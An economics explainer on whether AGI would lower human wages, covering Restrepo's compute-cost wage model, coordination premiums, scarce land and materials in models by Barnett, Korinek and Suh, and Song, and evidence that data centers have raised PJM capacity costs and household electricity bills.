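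Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and Thompson and colleagues think this leaves out much of what matters. They report that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Without better chips or algorithms, doubling computing power means doubling spending, and investors may stop before machines are cheap enough to replace people. If compute stopped growing at 100 times its current level and replacing a person took 10^16 operations a second, labor would keep 91 percent of income.

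Thompson and colleagues also doubt that extra compute helps equally with every kind of work. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which the best AI scored 16 percent in August 2025, after the cost per puzzle had risen more than a thousandfold. Newer models have since beaten that score. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which is better evidence for a slow transition. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

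The number of operations in a brain is only a rough stand-in for a compute-equivalent. Wages depend on how much compute the best available program uses to do a job, and that program doesn't have to work like a brain. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers with a tiny fraction of the operations a brain performs, while a robot might use more operations than a brain to fold laundry. Chips can also run all day, while people sleep and take weekends off.

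Better programs can also reduce the compute needed to replace a person, and each tenfold reduction brings the dates in the table forward by about two and a half years. Thompson and colleagues cite research on language models in which better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute. Raw operations are an imperfect measure of what the machines can do. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year when capacity in raw operations grew 2.6 times.

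### The no-AGI zone

Labor's share of income can shrink without pay falling. Restrepo argues that total wages after AGI can't be lower than they were before any AI existed, because people could always set up a zone without AGI and work there as they used to.

Suppose ten people of average skill move to such a zone. Each takes 5 hours and 20 minutes to produce a set of five reports and one meal, so together they make about 1.9 sets an hour. The rest of the economy loses what they were producing there, which at a wage of 1.2 sets an hour each is 12 sets an hour, so the move lowers total output. A competitive economy already arranges its workers to produce as much as possible, so no such move can raise total output. The average wage outside must therefore be at least what people could make in the zone.

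The argument depends on constant returns to scale, because a small group has to be as productive per person as the whole economy was before AI. A real town of ten people would have no hospital or power station. The argument also concerns the average wage, so people with some skills can lose a great deal while others gain. Finally, it depends on compute and labor being the only scarce inputs, and Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone has to compete with AI for something else, such as land or energy.

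The wage the proof guarantees may also be very low. When AI became ten times better at cooking, the cook's pay fell 84 percent, from 1.2 sets an hour to 0.19, which is exactly what a person could make in the zone. The proof still held because it compares AGI with an economy that has no AI. Samuelson's American workers were in a similar position when their pay fell to what they would earn without trade.

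Thompson and colleagues make this objection about today's workers, whose economy is already partly automated. They think it is unclear whether moving to full automation would benefit these workers, and cite research by Thompson and David Autor finding that wages have tended to fall when machines took over a job's most expert tasks. They also question whether employers would still pay people their marginal product if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

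### Sudden and gradual transitions

How wages reach their long-run level depends on whether good algorithms or enough compute arrives first. Suppose that at first no AI can do either job, and each person makes 0.19 sets an hour. The world already has 1,000 units of compute when someone invents software that writes reports. All 100 people switch to cooking and make 300 meals an hour, while 75 units of compute are used to write the 1,500 reports that go with them. The other 925 units sit idle, so nobody can charge rent for compute. The cooks receive the whole output, 3 sets an hour each.

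Then someone invents software that cooks. Output jumps from 300 sets an hour to 2,520, but pay drops from 3 sets to 1.2. The cooks had been earning a premium because only people could do the job that limited output. Restrepo shows that when algorithms are the constraint, wages for a skill always drop suddenly once AI can do the last of its tasks. Before that, wages can jump in either direction, and some workers earn large premiums while others suddenly lose their jobs. Rapidly rising wages could therefore come just before a sharp fall.

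If both programs exist from the start and compute grows slowly, the cooks' pay rises with compute from 0.19 to 1.2 sets an hour and never reaches 3. In Restrepo's general version of this case, AI takes over a person's tasks in order, starting with those that need the least compute. Pay for a particular skill can fall for a while as people move between tasks, but total wages rise throughout. Wages rise this smoothly only if all work is a bottleneck and more compute in one area raises the value of labor in others.

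Restrepo thinks the real transition could mix the two cases. In his slides, he suggests that demand for compute from its best uses, such as scientific research, may keep AI out of the rest of the economy for a time. This is Smith's mechanism, but it lasts only until there is enough compute. The rationing of 2026 looks like a shortage of compute, though only for tasks that AI can already do. Many other jobs still lack the necessary algorithms, and workers in them should expect the more abrupt path.

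### When people coordinate better than AI

Much of the model depends on constant returns, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that they apply. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth however much work AI does. People also change what they buy as they get richer, for example by spending more of their income on healthcare and education. Doubling every kind of work may therefore not make them twice as well off.

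*Organizing Intelligence*, by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, drops the assumption of constant returns for firms. In their model, a firm's output per worker depends on its size and on how well its members, whether people or copies of an AI, coordinate. With constant returns, the model gives the same wages as a task model. Without constant returns, a person who is worse than the AI at every task can still earn more than the rent for a copy of it, by making the firm's other members more productive.

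In one version, the most that a firm staffed only by AI would pay for a person, as a multiple of the rent for one copy, is

b / r = best relative task productivity + (coordination gap) × log(1 + m)

where b is the firm's bid, r is the rent and m is the number of copies. The coordination gap is the person's coordination score minus the AI's. Suppose a person is half as productive as the AI even at their best task, but scores 0.95 for coordination while the AI scores 0.75. In a firm of 20 copies, the person is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.04 = 1.11 times the rent for a copy. In a firm of only 3 copies, they are worth 0.78 times the rent. Good coordinators are worth more in larger firms because more colleagues benefit.

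This is consistent with Restrepo's wage formula. If reproducing what a person does takes 1.11 copies of an AI, that person should earn 1.11 times the rent for one copy. The formula caps a person's wage at the cost of the compute needed to do their job, and some jobs could need much more compute than a single AI uses.

Imas, Koh and Legg model an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators, in which running one copy of an AI costs 1. Before AI, coders and writers each earn 4.15 and coordinators each earn 2.41. When AI matches the average person's competence and coordination, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but competition from AI firms lowers the price of what they produce. Wages fall to 2.90 for coders and writers and 1.30 for coordinators, which is still more than the cost of running a copy.

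Then AI becomes better than everyone at coding and writing, but not at coordination. The coordinators, who were the weakest workers when tested alone, now earn 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the specialists. Both wages are less than half the cost of a copy. People who coordinate well can earn more than the AI they work with, but they don't always.

The advantage also disappears if AI learns to coordinate. Past a certain level, each additional copy makes the others productive enough that a larger AI firm always produces more per member than a smaller one. In the example, some coordinators lose their jobs while all the coders and writers keep theirs. If AI also surpasses everyone at coding and writing, both coordinators are out of work. The specialists are still employed in a small market, but the paper doesn't examine what would happen to them if AI improved further.

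Current AI systems are well short of that level. *Organizing Intelligence* cites estimates by Toby Ord which imply that doubling the number of AI agents on a problem raises their output by roughly 40 to 60 percent. According to the paper, this probably understates what teams of agents are worth, because it leaves out the value of finishing sooner.

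## Land, energy and materials that people and AI both need

Restrepo proves that average wages can't fall below their pre-AI level, but the proof assumes that compute and labor are the only scarce inputs. Most work also takes land, energy or materials, and AI needs these too. If AI owners outbid the cook from the earlier example for her kitchen and fuel, she loses both her job and the option of cooking for herself.

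### A staple maker who has to buy her material

Suppose that a person can turn one unit of material into 2 staples in an hour. An AI makes 3 staples from the same unit, using compute that costs *k* staples. Nobody can produce more of the material, and the owners of AI could use all of it. Each of them will pay up to 3 − *k* staples for a unit, since that is what remains after the compute bill, and competition pushes the price up to that level. The person has to pay the same price, so out of her 2 staples she keeps

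2 − (3 − k) = k − 1

If *k* is 1.5, a unit of material costs 1.5 staples and she earns 0.5 staples an hour. If *k* is 0.5, a unit costs 2.5 staples, which is more than the 2 she can make from it. She can't find paid work, because an employer who gave her a unit of material would lose half a staple even if she worked for free.

A worker who makes less than an AI from the same material may still have a comparative advantage. Suppose she can make 2 staples or 1 paperclip from a unit of material, while an AI can make 3 of either. She gives up half a paperclip for each staple, while the AI gives up a whole one, so if she makes anything, it should be staples. Ricardo's principle also implies that she does no worse with trade than without it. But if she owns no material, she would produce nothing without trade, so even a wage of zero would satisfy the principle.

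In Restrepo's model, an hour of work is worth the compute it saves. In this example, the worker saves compute but uses more material than an AI, which could make the same 2 staples from two thirds of a unit. When *k* is 1.5, the compute she saves is worth 1 staple and the extra material she uses is worth 0.5. When *k* is 0.5, the compute is worth only 0.33 of a staple and the extra material is worth 0.83.

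Her pay can fall below what she needs to live on long before it reaches zero. Suppose she also needs to eat one unit of the same material every day.

| Cost of compute, *k* | Price of a unit of material | Her pay per hour | Hours of work to buy a day's food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | No paid work | – |

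Cheaper compute lowers the worker's pay and raises the price of her food. At a compute cost of 1.1, she still has a job, but she would have to work 19 hours a day to pay for her food.

A commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* draws the harshest conclusion from this kind of example. If AIs can replace people perfectly and need fewer physical resources to run, the commenter argues, it would make more sense to use the resources that keep people alive for more AI labor. That is correct about what maximizes output, but only where the material is scarce. If there were more of it than people and AIs could use, it would cost nothing, and the person in the example would keep both her staples however cheap compute became.

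### Barnett's argument about the whole economy

Matthew Barnett (2025), in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, applies similar reasoning to the economy as a whole. He starts with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula that gives each input a fixed exponent:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is productivity, meaning how much the economy gets out of given inputs. The wage is the marginal product of labor:

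W = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

Because *a* is less than 1, extra labor lowers the wage if nothing else changes. AGI that can do any job has the same effect as a huge increase in the labor supply. If *a* is 0.6 and the number of workers, including AIs, grows tenfold, the wage falls by 60 percent.

Barnett thinks this could happen soon after AGI arrives. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would take years of planning and permits, so AIs could multiply much faster than the equipment they work with. But investors can eventually build more railroads. If the exponents add up to 1 and capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to where it started. AIs could also speed up construction and research, and Barnett thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years after AGI.

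He is more pessimistic about the long run, because investment can't create land. If T stands for land, the formula becomes

Y = A × L^a × K^b × T^c

where the three exponents add up to 1. Multiplying labor and capital by ten no longer multiplies output by ten, and if *c* is 0.1, the wage falls by 21 percent. Barnett compares this to the world before the Industrial Revolution, when farmland was scarce and population growth kept pushing wages down to subsistence. Since then technology has improved faster than the population has grown. He argues that this can't go on forever, since productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

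Wages used to have a natural floor because when workers earned too little to survive, some of them died, labor became scarcer and wages recovered. If AIs can do the same work, the death of human workers no longer makes labor scarce, and wages can fall as low as the cost of running an AI. Barnett expects that cost to fall below what a person needs to survive, even if computers never become more energy-efficient than brains, because people tire and lose concentration.

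People need energy while they sleep and rest, so their work takes more energy than an AI's even when both use the same power. Suppose a person and an AI each use 100 watts and do the same work in an hour. A person who works eight hours a day needs energy for all twenty-four, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours, while the AI uses 0.8 kilowatt-hours for the same work. If owners keep adding AIs until each one earns just enough to pay for its electricity, the person's wage would cover a third of her energy needs at electricity prices. It would cover less in practice because food costs more than electricity per unit of energy, but AIs would also have to earn enough to cover their hardware, which would raise the wage.

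In the Epoch AI essay, Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. His formulas don't produce these dates. He thinks technology is far from its physical limits, so the 2045 forecast must rest mainly on AIs multiplying faster than factories and infrastructure. He allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period in which nobody trusts AI to manage or govern.

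The forecasts are about wages, and Barnett is broadly optimistic about how people will live. He expects them to get by on investments, welfare payments and charity, although he doesn't rule out them losing their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution.

An economy could boom even if most people couldn't afford food, because the owners of AI and land can sell to each other. In the staples example, the owners of material and compute share all the staples, and the market keeps working when the staple maker goes hungry. Critics of the essay find this hard to believe and ask who would buy the output. Their argument that governments would step in is stronger, and Barnett also expects this.

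They also object to treating AI as labor, because machines are capital and two centuries of added capital have raised wages. But a power loom needed an operator, so more looms made operators more valuable. AGI by definition needs no operator, whether or not it is called capital. The critics have a better case about the pace of change, since licensing rules, the consequences of mistakes and customers' wish to deal with a person could keep AI out of some jobs long after it can do them. They also find it absurd to worry about wages in a civilization that has reached the limits of physics. Such a civilization could feed everyone with a tiny part of its output, but people who own nothing would depend on someone choosing to feed them.

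### Korinek and Suh's fixed factor

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study scarce resources in a task model in which machines gradually learn to do more complex tasks. They add a fixed factor, M, which stands for minerals or matter but could also be land, space or sunlight. They expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks in the short term but count them as capital, because investors can build more of them. Once machines can do enough of the work that labor is no longer scarce, output is

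Y = A × (K + L)^α × M^(1 − α)

The formula adds capital and labor together because a unit of capital now does the same work as a person. The exponent α (a different quantity from Restrepo's α) is the share of output that pays for work, whoever or whatever does it, and the owners of M receive the rest. The wage equals R, the return on a unit of capital:

w = R = α × A × (K + L)^(α − 1) × M^(1 − α)

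If α were 1, the wage would equal A however many machines there were. When α is below 1, each new machine leaves less of M for workers and the other machines to use. The table shows what happens if K + L grows a hundredfold while A and M stay the same.

| | α = 0.9 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 63 times as large | 16 times as large |
| Wage | Falls 37% | Falls 84% |
| Rise in A that restores the wage | 1.6 times | 6.3 times |
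| Time needed if A grows 2% a year | 23 years | 93 years |
| Time needed if A grows 10% a year | 5 years | 19 years |

Natural resources earn only a small part of national income today, so 0.9 is closer to present conditions than 0.6. At 0.9, technical progress at an ordinary pace would offset the wage loss from a hundredfold increase in machines within a generation. But the formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which keeps the resource owners' share of income constant. If work can't easily replace land or minerals, their owners' share grows as machines multiply, and the wage falls further than the table shows.

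A worker who needs land is also much worse off than one who needs manufactured goods. The rent on a unit of M rises in line with output, 63-fold in one column and 16-fold in the other. In both columns, an hour's pay rents one hundredth as much of M as before. Technical progress doesn't change this figure, because increasing A raises wages and rents by the same proportion. To make land affordable again, progress would have to make each hectare more productive, for example through higher crop yields or taller buildings.

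Progress also attracts more machines. In the long run of Korinek and Suh's model, people go on investing until the return on capital just covers the interest they require, ρ, and the rate at which machines wear out, δ. Wages settle at the same level:

w = R = ρ + δ

Suppose investors want a 4 percent annual return, machines lose 6 percent of their value a year and a $100,000 machine can do a person's job. That person then earns $10,000 a year, the annual cost of the machine. A one-time improvement in technology raises the wage only until investors have added enough machines to bring the return back down to 4 percent. The times in the table are therefore too optimistic if the number of machines keeps responding to progress.

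Korinek and Suh find that when a factor of production is fixed, labor stops being scarce in finite time, even if there are always some tasks that machines can't yet do. In their main model, which has no fixed factor, wages can rise forever if machines take over the remaining tasks slowly enough, because growing capital makes those tasks ever more valuable. A fixed factor limits how much capital can grow. If the limit is nine units per worker, labor is no longer scarce once machines can do 90 percent of tasks. From then on, there are more workers than the remaining tasks can use, and some of them have to compete directly with machines.

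In the paper's simulation, the fixed factor, M, receives 10 percent of income, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. These aren't forecasts, because the simulation holds the level of technology, A, constant. In a separate extension, AI also does research and there is no fixed factor. Technology eventually advances so fast that wages grow without limit. Korinek and Suh expect that AI will speed up research and that fixed factors will eventually hold back growth, but they don't model the two together, so we can't tell from their results which effect would be larger at a given time.

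### Horses, a river and a famine

Horses are the standard example of workers who lost their jobs to machines despite having a comparative advantage, which in their case was pulling things. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses needed city land for stables and people's time for care, and both were worth more in other uses after motor vehicles arrived. Food wasn't the main problem, as Smith explains in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, because calories became cheaper over time. If a horse earns $3 a day by hauling goods, and its stall and groom could earn $4 elsewhere, its owner is better off without it.

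A discussion in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* emphasizes that Ricardo's England and Portugal could each make both goods without trade. Horses had no such fallback, because a horse without its own pasture can't refuse a bad deal and live off its own work. A person who rents a home and owns no land is in a similar position, apart from any savings.

Unlike people, horses also couldn't learn new trades, own property or vote. Their numbers fell because their owners stopped breeding them and sent many to slaughter, whereas the number of people doesn't depend on how many workers employers want. Competition for land would therefore affect people's pay and living costs long before it affected the size of the population. Horse numbers in the United States later recovered somewhat because people enjoy riding. Similarly, customers who want a human therapist or waiter could keep some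 people in work.

Smith also gives two examples of shortages that arose because a resource went to other uses. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, farmers grew cash crops on land that could have grown food, which may have worsened a famine that killed millions. In both cases, Smith writes, market forces sent local resources to rich people far away. He spends only a sentence on each, so they work better as illustrations than as evidence.

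The Indian case is closer to the staples example. When a field earns more from cotton than from grain, its owner can switch crops and buy food with the proceeds. A landless laborer has to pay the higher price of grain out of the same wage, and may also lose work if the new crop needs fewer workers. But drought and colonial rule also shaped who starved, so market prices explain only part of what happened.

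The Colorado River fits less well. Much of its water goes to farms because they hold old legal rights to it, and cities often pay farmers to give some up. Households there are short of water because others owned the rights first, and many of them would win a pure bidding contest. The law can thus keep a scarce resource from the highest bidder, and Smith wants it to do the same with energy if AI ever threatens people's supply. He thinks most governments would act before people starved, by limiting AI's energy use or taxing its owners.

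### Whether AI would make land and energy more plentiful

Restrepo doubts that sharing resources with AI would do much harm to workers as a group, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, though he doesn't estimate by how much. Energy is easier to expand than land, because AI could help design and build more power plants. But solar farms need land, and other plants need fuel, cooling and a site, so adding energy can move the shortage to a different input.

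In Korinek and Suh's formula, with A unchanged, the usable amount of M must grow as fast as K + L to keep the wage from falling. If K + L grows a hundredfold and M grows only tenfold, the wage falls by 21 percent when α is 0.9 and by 60 percent when α is 0.6. If M did not grow at all, the wage would fall by 37 percent and 84 percent respectively. Finding new mineral deposits and using less of a mineral in each chip both increase the usable amount of M.

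Falling prices for AI's products don't necessarily drive up rents either. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people can either consume directly or use to make the automated good. If everyone has the same relative taste for land and the general resource, total land rent is

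rent = (β / γ) × (M − qX)

where β and γ measure how much people value land and the general resource. M here is the amount of the general resource, q is the price of the automated good and X is the quantity people buy. Rent rises only if qX, total spending on the automated good, falls.

Suppose that β and γ are equal, M is 100 and people spend 40 on the automated good, so that land rent is 60. If the price of the automated good halves and people buy one and a half times as much, they spend 30 and rent rises to 70. If they buy two and a half times as much, they spend 50 and rent falls to 50. Whether cheap AI pushes up rents therefore depends on how much more of its output people buy when the price drops.

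Song also shows that a resource in fixed supply can become cheap. If people want only a certain amount of the automated good and better technology gets more out of each unit of the resource, the resource's rent eventually falls towards zero. Song works this out for a fixed stock of compute, but the same could happen to farmland if yields rose much faster than the demand for food. The rent persists if the resource limits output in a way that technology can't get around and people still want more of the good.

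These results are theoretical, and Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations, simulations and drafting. The model also leaves out the kind of competition that ruins the staple maker. In the model, the automated good takes no land to produce, so land becomes more expensive only when consumers have more money to spend on it. If data centers and robots need land, their owners bid for it directly, and rents could rise even while spending on AI's output grows.

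### People who own only their labor

In a footnote, Restrepo makes the stronger argument that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce factors would rise even if land and energy stayed fixed. People own those factors just as they own their labor, so AGI can't make them collectively worse off, even if they receive none of the income from compute. The reasoning is the same as for the no-AGI zone, except that the people who move there take their share of the land with them.

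The staple maker is much better off if she owns a unit of material for each hour she works. On her own she would make 2 staples from it. When *k* is 1.5, the material is worth 1.5 staples and her work earns 0.5, for a total of 2. When *k* is 0.5, she can stop working and sell the material for 2.5. Cheap compute therefore makes her richer, though it would leave her with no income from staples if she had to buy the material.

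Korinek and Suh's formula gives the same result on a larger scale. Suppose output is 1 before there are any machines and α is 0.9, so workers receive 0.9 and the owners of M receive 0.1. After K + L grows a hundredfold, wages total 0.57 and the owners of M receive 6.31. Excluding income from machines, the two groups together receive 6.88, almost seven times as much as before, even though wages have fallen by 37 percent.

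Someone who lives only on wages loses 37 percent, but fairly small holdings would make up the loss. A worker who owned a little over 5 percent of the average person's share of M would have the same total income as before. When α is 0.6, the figure is about 8.5 percent. She would need more if she spent much of her income on rent or food, because their prices rise most.

Song's model also gives a formula for how much of the fixed good each person can use once spending on the automated good has settled. If people value land and the general resource equally, each person's share of land use is the average of her share of land ownership and her share of all other purchasing power. Someone with average purchasing power and no land can use half as much land as the average person. If she relied mostly on wages, and falling wages have cut her purchasing power to a tenth of the average, she can use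 only a twentieth as much land as the average person.

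## Whether data centers already outbid other users

The staple maker loses her living because the owners of AI bid up the price of a material she also needs. Data centers and households already both need electricity, and economists can measure what happens to its price. Today's bidders are companies owned by people, and the extra cost is small compared with most household incomes. The evidence can therefore show whether demand for AI raises the prices other people pay, but not whether it could one day make them destitute.

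### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Their consumption grew 17 percent in 2025, while total electricity demand grew 3 percent, the agency reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 percent of the world total, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

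Data centers account for a larger share of demand growth in the United States. Oil Price's *Data centers drove half of U.S. power demand growth in 2025* (2026) takes its estimate of one half from the same agency. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) cites a Harvard-led estimate that 403 of the country's largest data centers used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year. That is roughly 2 percent of American electricity, excluding use by smaller data centers. In Virginia, which has the most data centers, they use over 20 percent of the state's electricity.

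Even a few percent more demand from data centers can raise the price of electricity for everyone, because electricity is hard to store and new power plants take years to build.

### What happened in PJM's auctions

The clearest case comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power plant owners to keep their plants available for when demand peaks, and customers pay for this through their bills. It forecasts the peak, works out how much capacity it needs and buys that capacity at auction. Every winning plant gets the same price, so a higher forecast raises the payment to all of them. In the July 2026 auction, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt per day, or $16.4 billion for the year starting in June 2028.

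Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates what each auction would have cost without data centers. The table combines these estimates, listed by year in Hammer's *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*, with the prices and totals in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Part due to data centers | Cost without them |
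|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | $10.1 billion |

Data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the total over the last four auctions. But they explain less than half of the rise from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion. Hammer points to other causes: more than 9 gigawatts of plants retired between 2023 and 2025, new rules gave wind and solar less credit, and new plants waited a long time for grid connections.

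The data centers' part of the cost shrank even though their forecast demand grew from 7,927 to 21,470 megawatts, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). A price cap is the likely reason. PJM calculates that the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap. If the cost without data centers had stayed at $10.1 billion, their part would have been nearly $20 billion.

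Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that unbuilt data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28. Phillips's *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* reports that the utility company Exelon has since cut its forecast of likely data centers. The cut, made in the summer of 2026, was 11,000 megawatts, about as much as all of Maryland uses at its peak. Households can therefore pay more because of expected demand from data centers that are never built.

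Phillips, in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, advises caution about the monitor's estimate because the monitor also campaigns for a separate auction for data centers. PJM says the $16.4 billion overstates what customers pay, because some utilities own plants or have fixed their prices in advance. Neither point casts much doubt on the direction of the effect. PJM (2025) itself attributed nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts of growth in one year's peak forecast to data centers.

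### Why high prices brought so little new supply

Power plants are a reproducible factor, so a high price should attract builders until the price falls again, but so far it has attracted very few. Only 525 megawatts of the capacity that PJM bought in July 2026 came from new plants or improvements to old ones, down from 774 megawatts in the previous auction. That is 0.4 percent of the total, so almost all the money goes to owners of existing plants. PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for a reliable supply.

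The cap may deter some builders, as PJM warns, but with the same offers and no cap, PJM would have bought only 77 megawatts more in that auction, and the price would have been $554.72. PJM notes that owners might have made different offers if they had expected no cap. Over several years, a higher price could also persuade more companies to build.

Companies have reasons to delay building power plants. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes the delay to uncertainty about how many data centers will open and about PJM's rules, which PJM keeps revising. A company that builds a plant for a data center that never opens could be left with a plant nobody needs. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* also cites problems in global supply chains.

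*AI for AI* (2026), a mathematical model of investment in power plants, adds another reason. When a company that already owns many plants builds another, it lowers the price they all earn. Suppose it owns 10,000 megawatts and a new 500-megawatt plant would reduce the daily price per megawatt from $325 to $310. The new plant would earn $155,000 a day, but the old ones would earn $150,000 less, which leaves $5,000 a day to cover the cost of building. In the model, such an investor eventually almost stops building even while new data centers keep arriving. A newcomer with no existing plants would not have this reason to hold back, so the result depends on how easily newcomers can enter.

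Memory chips are also in short supply. AI servers, phones and laptops all need them, and a factory that makes more for servers can make fewer for the rest. Suppose memory accounts for $40 of the cost of a $400 phone. If the price of memory doubles, the phone maker has to charge $40 more, accept less profit or fit less memory. The chip makers collect the higher price until new factories open. But a family can put off replacing a phone for another year, which it can't do with heating its home.

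Owners of suitable land can gain for longer, because nobody can make more land next to a transmission line. A farmer who owns such a field can sell it to a developer at a good price, but one who rents it may have to leave.

### What households pay

Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. The headline of E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) attributes an even larger first-quarter rise to data centers. PJM's market monitor gives a much lower estimate, finding that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour in the first half of the year, or 9.7 percent of the total. That figure covers only capacity, though, and Utility Dive (2026) notes that data centers also raise the price of the electricity itself and the cost of transmission. The full effect is therefore larger than $11.11, but PJM has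 not published a figure for it.

Some of the increase has reached households. When monthly bills in New Jersey rose by $22.67 to $28.02 in June 2025, the state's utility board mainly blamed capacity prices, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*. David Lapp, who represents Maryland's utility customers, estimates that they pay $10 to $20 or more a month in added capacity charges, although Phillips notes that the source doesn't explain how he calculated this. An extra $20 a month, or $240 a year, is 0.3 percent of income for a household that earns $80,000 and 1.2 percent for one that earns $20,000.

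National studies find a smaller effect, or even the opposite one. A study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, real electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew most. Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025) quotes a summary of the study's main finding, that poles, wires and disaster protection raised rates the most. But data centers may have chosen states where power was already getting cheaper.

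*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), a study by researchers at the energy institute EPRI and the company Watershed, estimates that between 2015 and 2024, a 10 percent increase in data-center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4 percent. The study uses a statistical method meant to isolate data-center growth unrelated to local electricity prices.

A large customer can lower prices by helping to pay for the grid. Suppose a town's wires cost $100 million a year and carry a billion kilowatt-hours, which comes to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the electricity itself costs another 5 cents. If a data center uses an additional 250 million kilowatt-hours over the same wires, the cost of the wires falls to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the extra demand raises the price of electricity from 5 cents to 6, everyone pays 14 cents instead of 15. But if the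 town has to spend another $40 million a year on new wires, the price rises to 17.2 cents.

This also explains how wholesale prices can rise while household prices fall. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) report in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, that existing data centers have raised wholesale prices by 3 to 5 percent nationwide, and by much more in places where they cluster. If companies build every data center they have proposed and use them heavily, wholesale prices could rise by 50 percent by 2028. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt found that the first data center at a point on the grid adds $2.30 per megawatt-hour to the cost of congestion there, according to Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers*. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $2.30 more a month if its utility passed on the whole amount.

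In *New Study Confirms What We've Been Saying*, the industry lobby group NetChoice treats the EPRI and Watershed result as proof that data centers lower bills. But the study's data end in 2024, before customers in PJM began paying the high capacity prices in June 2025, and the researchers warn that limited supply could reverse the effect. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review of the research, finds that average prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then rose faster in 2025. It attributes this to several regional causes, not just growing demand.

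The findings are consistent with each other if a data center's effect on other customers' bills depends on spare capacity. A data center can lower those bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs when there is room, but it raises them when plants and wires are already full. PJM's shortage suggests that the grid is full in a growing part of the United States.

### Who should pay for new power plants

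Politicians have mostly tried to make data centers pay for the supply they need. *Anatomy of a Delay* (mestes, 2026) describes how the Trump administration and 13 governors agreed in January 2026 that data centers should pay the full cost of the new plants PJM would buy in a special auction. In March, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from higher prices.

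Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that companies can't keep this pledge under PJM's current rules. A data center that pays for its own capacity still raises the price of everyone else's. At $325 per megawatt-day, the 21,470 megawatts in PJM's forecast would cost data centers about $2.5 billion a year, but Monitoring Analytics estimates that their demand raises the total cost of capacity by $6.3 billion. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, so that their demand no longer sets the price households pay.

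PJM's first plan for the special auction would have spread the cost across all customers in each area. Federal regulators accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months, largely over who would pay. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM delayed the auction as a result. PJM's revised plan divides the cost according to the growth of large users.

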